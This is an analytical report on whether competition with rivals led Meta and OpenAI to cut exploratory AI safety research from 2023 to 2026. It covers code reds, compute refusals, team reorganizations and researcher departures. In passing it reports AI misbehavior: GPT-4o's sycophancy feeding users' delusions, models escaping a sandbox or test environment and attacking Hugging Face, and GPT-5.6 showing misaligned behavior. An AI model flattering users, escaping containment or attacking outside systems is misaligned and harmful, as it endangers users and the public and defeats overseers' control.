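By late January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Meta employees were circulating memos that urged the company to approve AI products faster, according to one employee who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Meta had released its own chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, but it attracted little interest. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said the bot was boring "because it was made safe", and blamed excessive caution about content. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's basic research group, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), said that the company always tried to keep its reviews efficient but that the priority was to make the right decisions.

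In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, as The Information first reported. Most members moved to its generative AI product group, which Meta had created that February, and others to AI infrastructure. The team had worked on problems such as bias in training data. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the former members would continue to support that work across the company.

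Meta broke up the team almost a year after ChatGPT's release and didn't present the move as a response to a rival. The staff went to the part of the company competing most directly with OpenAI, which is more informative than the date. Ethics specialists in a product group may have more influence over what it releases, but they have less freedom to study questions the group doesn't need answered.

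The first of two shocks in 2025 came in January, when DeepSeek released a model that rivaled leading American ones at a reported fraction of the cost. The Information reported that Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it and what Meta could copy for its Llama models. This was problemistic search that stayed very close to the problem. There were no reports that Meta reassigned safety researchers to this work.

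Then, in April, Meta released Llama 4. Developers found it weaker than they had expected, and critics complained that Meta had used a specially tuned version to place high in a popular ranking. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded with one of the largest spending campaigns in the industry. In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, and it hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organization called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta moved FAIR into this organization and offered researchers from rival companies enormous pay packages.

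On October 22, 2025, about six and a half months after Llama 4's release, Meta cut roughly 600 jobs from the new organization. The cuts affected FAIR, product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, the group of mostly new hires developing Meta's next models. TBD Lab kept recruiting. Wang told staff in a memo that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make a decision and that each person would have more responsibility. Meta encouraged those affected to apply for other jobs at the company.

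Wang attributed the cuts to bureaucracy, which may well be true. CNBC reported that people inside Meta considered the AI organization bloated, with FAIR and the product groups often competing for compute. A company can have too many researchers for its chips even without pressure from a rival. But Meta was hiring for one laboratory while it cut the others, so it was choosing among kinds of work, not just saving money. Managers at the newspapers Gilbert studied had likewise spent heavily while allowing less experimentation.

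FAIR's losses bear on exploratory safety research mainly by analogy. Its researchers worked on long-term questions with uncertain results, such as how a machine could learn about the physical world from video, and had few product-launch deadlines. March thought these features made exploration vulnerable. If Meta cut this work to concentrate on its next model, an alignment team with the same features would have been vulnerable too. But the cuts also reached product and infrastructure staff, and FAIR was not a safety group, so the cuts can't confirm the more specific prediction that a threatened company cuts exploratory safety research more than other exploratory research.

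## What lost resources at OpenAI after its December 2025 code red?

The code red delayed several commercial projects and paused OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Staff also said resources had tightened more broadly for researchers who did not work on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. But the fullest accounts of the episode, in the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, name no exploratory safety team that lost people or compute because of it.

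### Gemini 3 and Altman's memo

In November 2025 Gemini 3 passed OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a public ranking in which visitors put the same question to two models and pick the better answer. Google's Gemini app had also grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, as Kahn and colleagues reported. OpenAI was not making a profit and had promised more than $1 trillion to cloud companies and chipmakers, according to Associated Press (2025), so it needed ChatGPT to keep growing.

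In his December 1 memo, Altman asked staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. He put off work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that he also wanted side projects such as Sora to pause for eight weeks. PPC Land adds that he encouraged temporary transfers between teams and planned daily calls for the people responsible for improving ChatGPT.

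Altman delayed advertising and shopping, although both were expected to bring in a lot of money. He seems to have judged projects by whether they would soon improve ChatGPT rather than by whether they would make money. Most alignment research would rank low by that standard, but none of the projects he reportedly named was safety research.

If the code red affected safety researchers, it most likely did so through the temporary transfers. OpenAI had about 3,200 employees at the time, but the reports of the memo don't give the number who moved, the teams they left or when they returned. The transfers could therefore have included many safety researchers or none.

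Altman's first priority for the model was "better use of user signals", according to the Journal article reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). These signals include which of two answers a user prefers. OpenAI had relied on them heavily in training GPT-4o, an earlier model that became very popular but was also sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. Some users became delusional during long conversations with GPT-4o, and families later sued the company. By December, Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst of the problem. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

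Altman's instruction fits threat-rigidity quite well, because he was returning to a method that had already put OpenAI at the top of the same ranking. It also shows how a code red can affect safety without taking anything from a safety team. If a company relies more on a risky training method, its testers have more problems to catch with the same budget.

Executives also overruled some employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, to improve it. The Journal did not report that these employees were worried about safety. Simo told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that the code red had not directly determined its release date, though the extra resources had helped.

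### Earlier alerts

The December 2025 code red was not OpenAI's first, chief research officer Mark Chen confirmed, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). According to Quartz, the company also has milder yellow and orange alerts.

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, defended the code red as a standard business practice. "It's a way of forcing company focus," he said at a conference, according to *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025). He found it refreshing for a company "doing a bazillion things". An employee who worked on ChatGPT and coding products agreed, telling Kahn and colleagues that the company had been getting distracted and that the change was good for people on ChatGPT. Both may well be right about the benefits, but neither was speaking for the teams whose work had to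 wait.

Altman expected to end the code red in late January, after about eight weeks, which OpenAI said was longer than usual because of the holidays. Most three-year research projects could survive losing eight weeks, or about 5 percent of their time. A team that lost eight weeks every year would lose about 15 percent.

The start of this alert is also hard to date. OpenAI executives had declared a code orange in October to speed up ChatGPT's growth, after a disappointing reception for GPT-5 and the success of a Google image generator. The company was therefore already on alert in November, so comparing that month with December doesn't measure the code red against normal conditions.

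In spring 2025 OpenAI declared a code orange over sycophancy rather than a rival, and put more resources into understanding and fixing it, as the Journal article in Low describes. In October, the month of the growth alert, the company said that changes to GPT-5 had cut the share of responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines by 65 percent. The sycophancy work was on a product that hundreds of millions of people already used, so it was closer to release-bound safety work than to exploratory research. Still, OpenAI's leaders could use the same kind of alert to move resources toward safety when the problem was urgent enough.

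### Refused requests for compute

The most detailed evidence that the pressure had reached research came from a February 2026 Financial Times article, which The Irish Times carried as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to improving the language models behind ChatGPT.

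Several people close to the company said that in recent months, executives had often refused compute requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or had granted too little for them to validate their ideas. Too little compute can be almost as bad as none, because if a method's benefits appear only in a large model, researchers can't find out whether it works with a tenth of the compute that model requires.

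One former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other kinds of research, but people outside the main projects always felt like second-class citizens. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. Another former employee connected this to competition, saying that companies that want the best model every quarter have to concentrate on what they know best and expect to work. This closely fits March's concept of exploitation.

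Chen rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment" and that the company had hundreds of researcher-initiated projects on questions "beyond any single product".

Chen and the 10 employees could both be telling the truth, depending on what counts as long-term research. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took only about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. If Chen meant a majority of all compute, nearly all of the research share would have to count as long-term, including experiments meant to improve the next language model. He may count those experiments as long-term, since he described the long-term plan as leading to an "automated researcher", an AI system that does research itself. By that definition, a company could devote most of its compute to long-term research while refusing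 almost everyone who wanted to try something other than language models.

Most of the hundreds of projects could also have very small budgets, and a majority share could still be smaller than it was a year earlier. Figures for each kind of research before and after December would settle the matter, but Chen didn't give any.

The employees' account is good evidence that a long race with Google and Anthropic had narrowed OpenAI's research, but only weak evidence that the December code red did so. They spoke of refusals over "recent months", and one said that OpenAI had been winding down projects unrelated to language models over the past year, so some of the narrowing probably came before Gemini 3.

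The article is also weak evidence about safety research, because the people who struggled for compute were those who didn't work on language models. Much alignment research does study language models, such as an experiment on whether one GPT model can supervise another. Executives may have treated such an experiment as part of the favored work or as another distraction from ChatGPT. The employees quoted in the article did not say which.

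### Three departures

The Financial Times linked the change in strategy to the departures of three senior people: Jerry Tworek, Andrea Vallone and Tom Cunningham. They worked on different things, left at different times and had different complaints.

Tworek's case is the best evidence that OpenAI turned down exploratory work. He joined in 2019 and led its work on reasoning models, which go through a problem step by step before answering. He announced his departure on January 5, 2026, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*. That date fell within the code red's planned eight weeks. He told colleagues he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

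He wanted to research continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that leaders had rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a standoff with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

Part of their dispute was scientific. Pachocki thought OpenAI's existing design for language models was more promising than Tworek's approach, according to people familiar with the argument. Tworek disagrees because current models have no good way to update what they know after a failure, he later said in a podcast quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He doubts that a model should be called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, until it can get itself unstuck.

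Even at a company with no rivals, a chief scientist might refuse to fund an idea that seems unpromising, but a shortage of compute makes such disagreements matter more. With plenty of spare chips, Pachocki could have doubted the project and let Tworek try it anyway, as the theory of organizational slack suggests. Tworek himself blamed commercial priorities. He said that risky fundamental research was no longer possible at a company where measures such as user growth come first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He was explaining his own resignation, so he had reason to stress the company's failings over the weaknesses of his proposal.

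Continual learning research aims to make models more capable. If Tworek did lose his compute because of competition, that supports the claim that exploratory research in general suffers, but not the more specific prediction that safety research suffers most.

Of the three, only Vallone worked on safety. She founded OpenAI's model policy research team and spent her last year there on how ChatGPT should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on it or show signs of mental distress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users becoming attached to the chatbot.

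The code red can't explain her decision to leave, because Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, citing WIRED, had already reported in November 2025 that she would go at the end of the year. The growth push in October might have contributed, since a chatbot that people enjoy more may also be one they depend on more. But the sources on her departure did not describe a refused request for chips or a smaller team. Much of her research dealt with a problem in the current product, so it was less exploratory than most alignment research. She then took her expertise to the alignment team at Anthropic, a rival, so it was not lost to safety research.

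Cunningham, an economist, left earlier still, in September 2025, two months before Gemini 3. He had grown frustrated with limits on what he could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Four people told WIRED that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of the economics team.

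If Cunningham's colleagues are right, OpenAI restricted publication to protect its image, which it would have had reason to do even without a strong rival. His case bears on safety research only by analogy. A company that doesn't want to publish bad news about jobs may not want to publish bad news about its models' behavior either.

### "Side quests" and the end of Sora

By March 2026 OpenAI's leaders were more worried about Anthropic than Google. Anthropic had made a coding tool, Claude Code, that was popular with software developers, and businesses were buying Anthropic's other products too. Simo told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI must not miss its opportunity by being "distracted by side quests", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. She called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI was acting as if it were in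 a code red. Altman and Chen were choosing which work to cut back, and staff would learn their decisions within weeks.

By then, OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and it fell short of several monthly sales goals in 2026 as Anthropic gained ground, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). As Cyert and March would have predicted, its leaders looked for a solution close to the problem, in products for businesses and coders.

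About a week after Simo's speech, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that downloads of the app had fallen 45 percent by January and that Disney's planned $1 billion investment, part of a deal to license its characters, would not go ahead. At the same staff meeting, Altman also handed oversight of safety to Chen, according to The Information.

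*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, citing the Journal, reports that Sora was losing about $1 million a day. Sora's team had proposed training a new model to make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided this would cost too much. Before announcing the closure, the company had reportedly moved Sora's computing capacity to a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products.

The chips thus went to exploitation, as the claim predicts, but some staff moved toward what March calls exploration, even during a competitive scare. OpenAI redirected the Sora team, which had been supporting a consumer app, to longer-term projects, including robotics and world models, which simulate how objects move and affect one another. A spokesperson confirmed that the team would continue this research. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute the team received, and the team may gain little from the move if it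 has to run its experiments on chips that Spud doesn't use.

Greg Brockman, the company's president, explained the choice to Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that Sora and the GPT models are different branches of the technology, and that it is very hard to sustain both with limited compute. OpenAI would keep investing in image generation, which is popular in ChatGPT and uses the GPT design. His two highest priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and he said OpenAI wouldn't have enough compute even for those. Kantrowitz asked whether the company might miss something by betting so heavily on text models. Brockman replied, "Absolutely, yes," but he thought a company in this field had to make a bet.

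Brockman attributed the shift to better technology rather than fear of a rival. He said OpenAI had become convinced that its text models would lead to AGI, so it wanted to put more resources into them. He also told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had fallen behind on making its coding tools easy to use and had since caught up. His confidence in the GPT models matches Pachocki's side of the argument with Tworek, which suggests that OpenAI's leaders sincerely held this scientific view. Simo's speech is still good evidence that Anthropic affected the timing.

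OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora. The app was losing money while the company was preparing to sell shares. It had also drawn complaints about deepfakes and the unauthorized use of celebrities' likenesses, as Axios noted in *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. These problems would have made Sora a likely candidate for closure even if Anthropic had been far behind. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to an alignment team, which costs much less to run and doesn't have millions of users to disappoint or offend.

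### Where safety research fits in

Simo didn't publish a list of side quests, but journalists compiled their own. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* includes the Atlas web browser, shopping agents, new devices, a jobs platform, robotics and Sora, but not safety research.

This could mean that OpenAI left its exploratory safety researchers alone, or that journalists didn't notice what happened to them. Reporters will notice when an app with hundreds of thousands of daily users closes, but they would only learn of a refused request for chips if someone on the team told them. At least 10 people did talk to the Financial Times about resources, and several were unhappy. If OpenAI had taken away most of a safety team's compute that winter, there is a fair chance that one of them would have mentioned it. A smaller cut could easily have gone unreported.

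Compute also shifted unpredictably between teams during this period, according to former OpenAI employees whose accounts Quartz cites from the Journal. That would be a problem for any long experiment, including one on safety, but these accounts also describe the company as a whole rather than safety research specifically.

The episode supports the first three steps of the claim much better than the fourth. Google and Anthropic advanced, OpenAI's leaders openly treated this as a threat, and they concentrated resources on the products at risk. The evidence on the fourth step covers video generation, continual learning and other exploratory work on what AI can do. Some of that work lost resources, but it is not known whether exploratory safety research did too.

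OpenAI was still behind Anthropic in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion, and reported that Altman had admitted to "missteps" in products and in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. That month OpenAI nevertheless paused training of its most advanced models (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) and shifted resources toward safety, because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. As with sycophancy the year before, a safety failure led OpenAI to move resources that it would probably have used elsewhere if it had been responding only to competition. Some of those resources may have gone to containing that one model, which would be release-bound work.

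## Were OpenAI's safety teams reorganized because of competition?

OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is the best-documented case of an AI company refusing resources to exploratory safety research, but there is little evidence linking the team's decline to a particular rival. Since closing the team in May 2024, OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff at least five more times. Competition probably contributed to some of these changes, most clearly in 2026, when managers were trying to keep up with a faster release schedule.

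### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI set up Superalignment in July 2023 to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and gave it four years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. The team would study how AI could help people judge the work of other AI systems, and would train some models to misbehave on purpose to see whether its tests caught them. Separate work on the safety of current models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, would continue. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said success was not guaranteed, so Superalignment's research was exploratory by almost any definition.

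OpenAI's compute pledge was less specific than it sounded. The company promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to the team, and it expected "many teams to contribute". It could therefore have counted other teams' chips toward the 20 percent. The four-year schedule was also ambiguous, as one of Kahn's sources complained.

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. That is well below both 20 percent and 5 percent a year. It would fit a schedule that left most of the compute for the fourth year, but OpenAI closed the team within the first year.

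Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn. The team published its experiment on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the chip shortage had blocked more ambitious ideas.

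Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever left. Leike said that disagreements had reached a breaking point and called for cultural change (The National, 2024, *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat*). He complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company.

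Some of them kept doing similar research elsewhere at OpenAI, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). But he estimated that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 were left by August 2024. He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. This is the estimate of one critic, who had himself left in April. If it is roughly right, OpenAI lost almost half of these specialists within months, mostly because they quit rather than because managers moved them to product work.

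An essay in Lawfare treats the resignations as evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety work. It argues that people who believed AI could be catastrophic would otherwise have had no sensible reason to give up perhaps their best chance to prevent it. The essay also considers other explanations. Those who left might not have believed their own warnings, or OpenAI might have learned that its systems would be safe or would never be powerful enough to threaten the world, in which case closing the team would have been an ordinary business decision. A researcher who expects to get more done at another company also has a good reason to leave, even if OpenAI still cares about safety.

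Leike blamed OpenAI's focus on products, not a rival, and there is no record of OpenAI raising an alarm over a competitor in the months before he left. Office politics explains the timing better than competition does. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. His absence would explain why most of them said the compute shortage got worse after November.

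Altman also doubted some of the work itself. In the New Yorker interview that Tech Brew quotes, he said his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Competition may have contributed, because a company fighting for customers has fewer chips to spare for research that its chief executive doubts, but the known facts can be explained without a competitive shock.

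### Why the pledge didn't protect the team

Setting resources aside in advance is an obvious way to protect long-term research from short-term pressure. Superalignment's pledge created an expectation outside the company but failed to protect the team's research, because the team never controlled any of the compute. It had to request chips in the same quarterly reviews as everyone else, and the same executives could refuse.

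A pledge of a fixed amount of compute also matters less as a company grows. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and permanently reserved 20 of them, which is a generous reading of the promise. If its compute then grew 4.5-fold each year, the rate that Epoch AI's estimates imply for 2025, it would have about 2,025 units after two years, and the 20 reserved units would be about 1 percent of the total. OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while safety research fell far behind the models it was supposed to make safe.

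Nobody outside OpenAI could check the promise either, because the company didn't publish the team's share of compute. Most of what is known comes from anonymous sources, some of whom feared losing their equity because departing staff had to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause that let OpenAI take back equity, and that the company had never enforced it. A more useful pledge would state an amount of compute per quarter, name a researcher who could spend it without further approval, and let an outsider inspect the record. Executives could still cancel such a reserve in a crisis, but they would have to do so openly.

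### Five later changes

Two of the later changes affected small teams that dealt with policy and OpenAI's mission. The AGI Readiness team worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. OpenAI then disbanded the team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and the team's head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Stan.

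The other three took place between March and July 2026, when OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares.

| Date | Change | Nearest competitive shock | Reason given | Where the work and people went | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI closes AGI Readiness | None on record beforehand; DeepSeek's release came three months later | Brundage said he had done much of what he set out to do | Other departments | Loss of the team's leader |
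| February 2026 | OpenAI closes Mission Alignment | Gemini 3, three months earlier | No detailed public reason | Other groups; Achiam took a new role | Overlap with other teams |
| March 2026 | Altman hands safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer | Anthropic's gains, which Simo had called a "wake-up call" about a week earlier | Altman wanted to focus on money, supply chains and data centers | The safety team moved into the research organization | Planned share offering |
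| Early July 2026 | Safety teams start reporting to Mia Glaese, a research vice president | Anthropic's gains, almost four months earlier | Faster training, shorter release cycles and harder coordination | Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems | Turnover among leaders; planned share offering |
| Late July 2026 | OpenAI divides Preparedness work by subject | Anthropic's gains, more than four months earlier | Streamlining, though OpenAI denies closing the team | Senior staff in existing teams, who report to Jain | Planned share offering; a recent safety failure |

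The closures of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment are weak evidence about whether competition drove the reorganizations. Brundage had told executives and the board a fair amount about what he thought OpenAI needed to do, and OpenAI may have seen little point in keeping the team without him. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) describes the end of Mission Alignment as part of a pattern in which OpenAI keeps removing the people responsible for safety. OpenAI has repeatedly closed such teams, but policy and mission teams need few chips, so closing them would have freed almost none for a product race.

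The change in March fits the claim better. The Information, as quoted in Parekh's *AI*, reported that Altman gave up direct oversight of safety to concentrate on raising capital and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". It added that the changes came as OpenAI competed with Anthropic for customers and investors. Threat-rigidity would predict this kind of shift in a chief executive's attention. It may not have hurt safety research, though, because Chen may have had more time for it than Altman did and was closer to the models.

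Chen's explanation of the July change is the most direct evidence that speed affected how OpenAI organized safety. In a memo that Zeff reported for WIRED, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them at much shorter intervals, which made coordinating safety work harder than ever. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the reorganization. That same week, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and said the model showed concerning kinds of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones.

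Competition with Anthropic and Google probably contributed to the shorter release cycles, though Chen didn't mention a rival and improved methods may also be part of the reason. Chen described growing pressure on the safety work required for releases, which the claim also predicts, but he didn't say that OpenAI was cutting exploratory work to meet it. But Glaese, already head of alignment, now managed both long-term alignment research and the teams that prepare models for launch, and could quietly move researchers from one to the other.

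*OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) linked that month's departures to preparations for the share offering and noted that several former OpenAI staff had gone to Anthropic. A company preparing to sell shares might simplify its management even if it had no strong rivals.

### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The report came weeks after some of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, as Constantin reports. The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

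The two accounts differ mainly on whether several specialists who report to the same executive are still a team. In both, senior staff take responsibility for separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture, which could matter if a model's abilities in two fields were more dangerous together than separately. But if all the specialists report to Jain, she may be able to combine their findings.

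The team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February. He was to focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, according to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story. Studying the effects of self-improvement is more exploratory than testing the next model for dangerous abilities, so at least one senior person may have moved toward exploratory work, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favor of eye-catching products.

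Preparedness's leadership was also unstable before 2026. Obsolete reported in 2025 that OpenAI's top official for catastrophic risk had stepped down abruptly. A team that keeps losing its leaders is easier to split up, regardless of what competitors do.

### Testing the dates

If competitive shocks caused these reorganizations, the changes should cluster in the months after a shock. But with so few changes, some clustering is likely by chance. Suppose that shock periods cover half the calendar and that five reorganizations fall on random dates. Each one then has an even chance of landing in a shock period, which gives 32 equally likely outcomes. Exactly three reorganizations land in a shock period in 10 of these outcomes, four in 5, and all five in 1. Three or more would therefore land there by chance half the time, and four or more 19 percent of the time. All five would do so 3 percent of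 the time, and only that result would be hard to attribute to chance.

The same method can be applied to the actual dates, which span the 27 months from May 2024 through July 2026. OpenAI's leaders are known to have raised an alarm over DeepSeek in January 2025, ChatGPT's growth in October 2025, Gemini 3 in December 2025, and Anthropic in March 2026. If each alarm starts a three-month shock period, these periods cover 11 of the 27 months, and if each period lasts six months, they cover 16. The five reorganizations are the end of Superalignment, the two closures of small teams, and the two changes in July 2026. Including Altman's handover to Chen makes six.

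| Length of shock period | Share of the calendar | Reorganizations inside | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 41% | 1 of 5 | 93% |
| 3 months, with the handover to Chen | 41% | 2 of 6 | 78% |
| 6 months | 59% | 3 of 5 | 67% |
| 6 months, with the handover to Chen | 59% | 4 of 6 | 53% |

None of these results is unusual, and they depend heavily on the length chosen for the shock period. Most reorganizations count as following a shock if the period is six months, but fewer than half do if it is three.

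The list of alarms is probably also incomplete. OpenAI declared a code red over Claude on an unknown date, and there may have been others that never became public. The calculation also treats the reorganizations as independent, but the three between March and July 2026 look like steps in one longer process. In late March the safety team stopped reporting to Altman, by mid-July it reported to a vice president, and by August that vice president's head of safety ran Preparedness.

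Even with perfect dates, this test could detect only the effect of sudden shocks. If OpenAI has felt threatened almost continuously since 2025, there are few calm months to compare against, so finding no cluster doesn't rule out a general effect of competition. Chen's memo is better evidence of such an effect than the timing of the reorganizations, because he was in charge of the change and explained why he made it.

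### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay published in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which guides its work on severe risks, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

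Robinson argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He called for the rigor of a nuclear plant (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI practices "iterative deployment", which means releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson called this trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). A week later, he repeated his criticism of OpenAI's culture in an NPR interview (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it continues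 to strengthen its safety and security practices.

Some people online replied that employees who leave an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much of its stock they own and have sold. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether launches leave enough time for safety work. On that question, Robinson and Chen both started from the fact that OpenAI releases models quickly, but Chen concluded that safety staff should work more closely with model developers, and Robinson that the company needed to be much more careful.

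The essay is good evidence about safety work tied to releases, but weaker evidence about exploratory research, which was not Robinson's job. It suggests that even the safety work a launch depends on can suffer when launches come too fast, as it did at Boeing. A culture built on trial and error also can't be a reaction to one rival's release, though a race would make its harms worse.

### Three dismissals

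OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, announced two days before Robinson's essay appeared, was a separate matter. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, which covered the resignation, reported no connection between it and the dismissals. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) names the three as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and reports that all of them had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

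OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and later added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disagree. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, even though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its "near-term interests". These accounts appear in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

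Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, said that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal. OpenAI hasn't said what kind it was, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. Neither side blamed a rival company. The dismissals took three people away from safety work, but they are not evidence that OpenAI moved resources to a product because of competition.

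The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, this could affect exploratory research too, because people who study unwelcome possibilities have to be able to report them. That harm would come from how the company handles information, and it might be just as great without competition.

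### Should safety researchers work inside model development?

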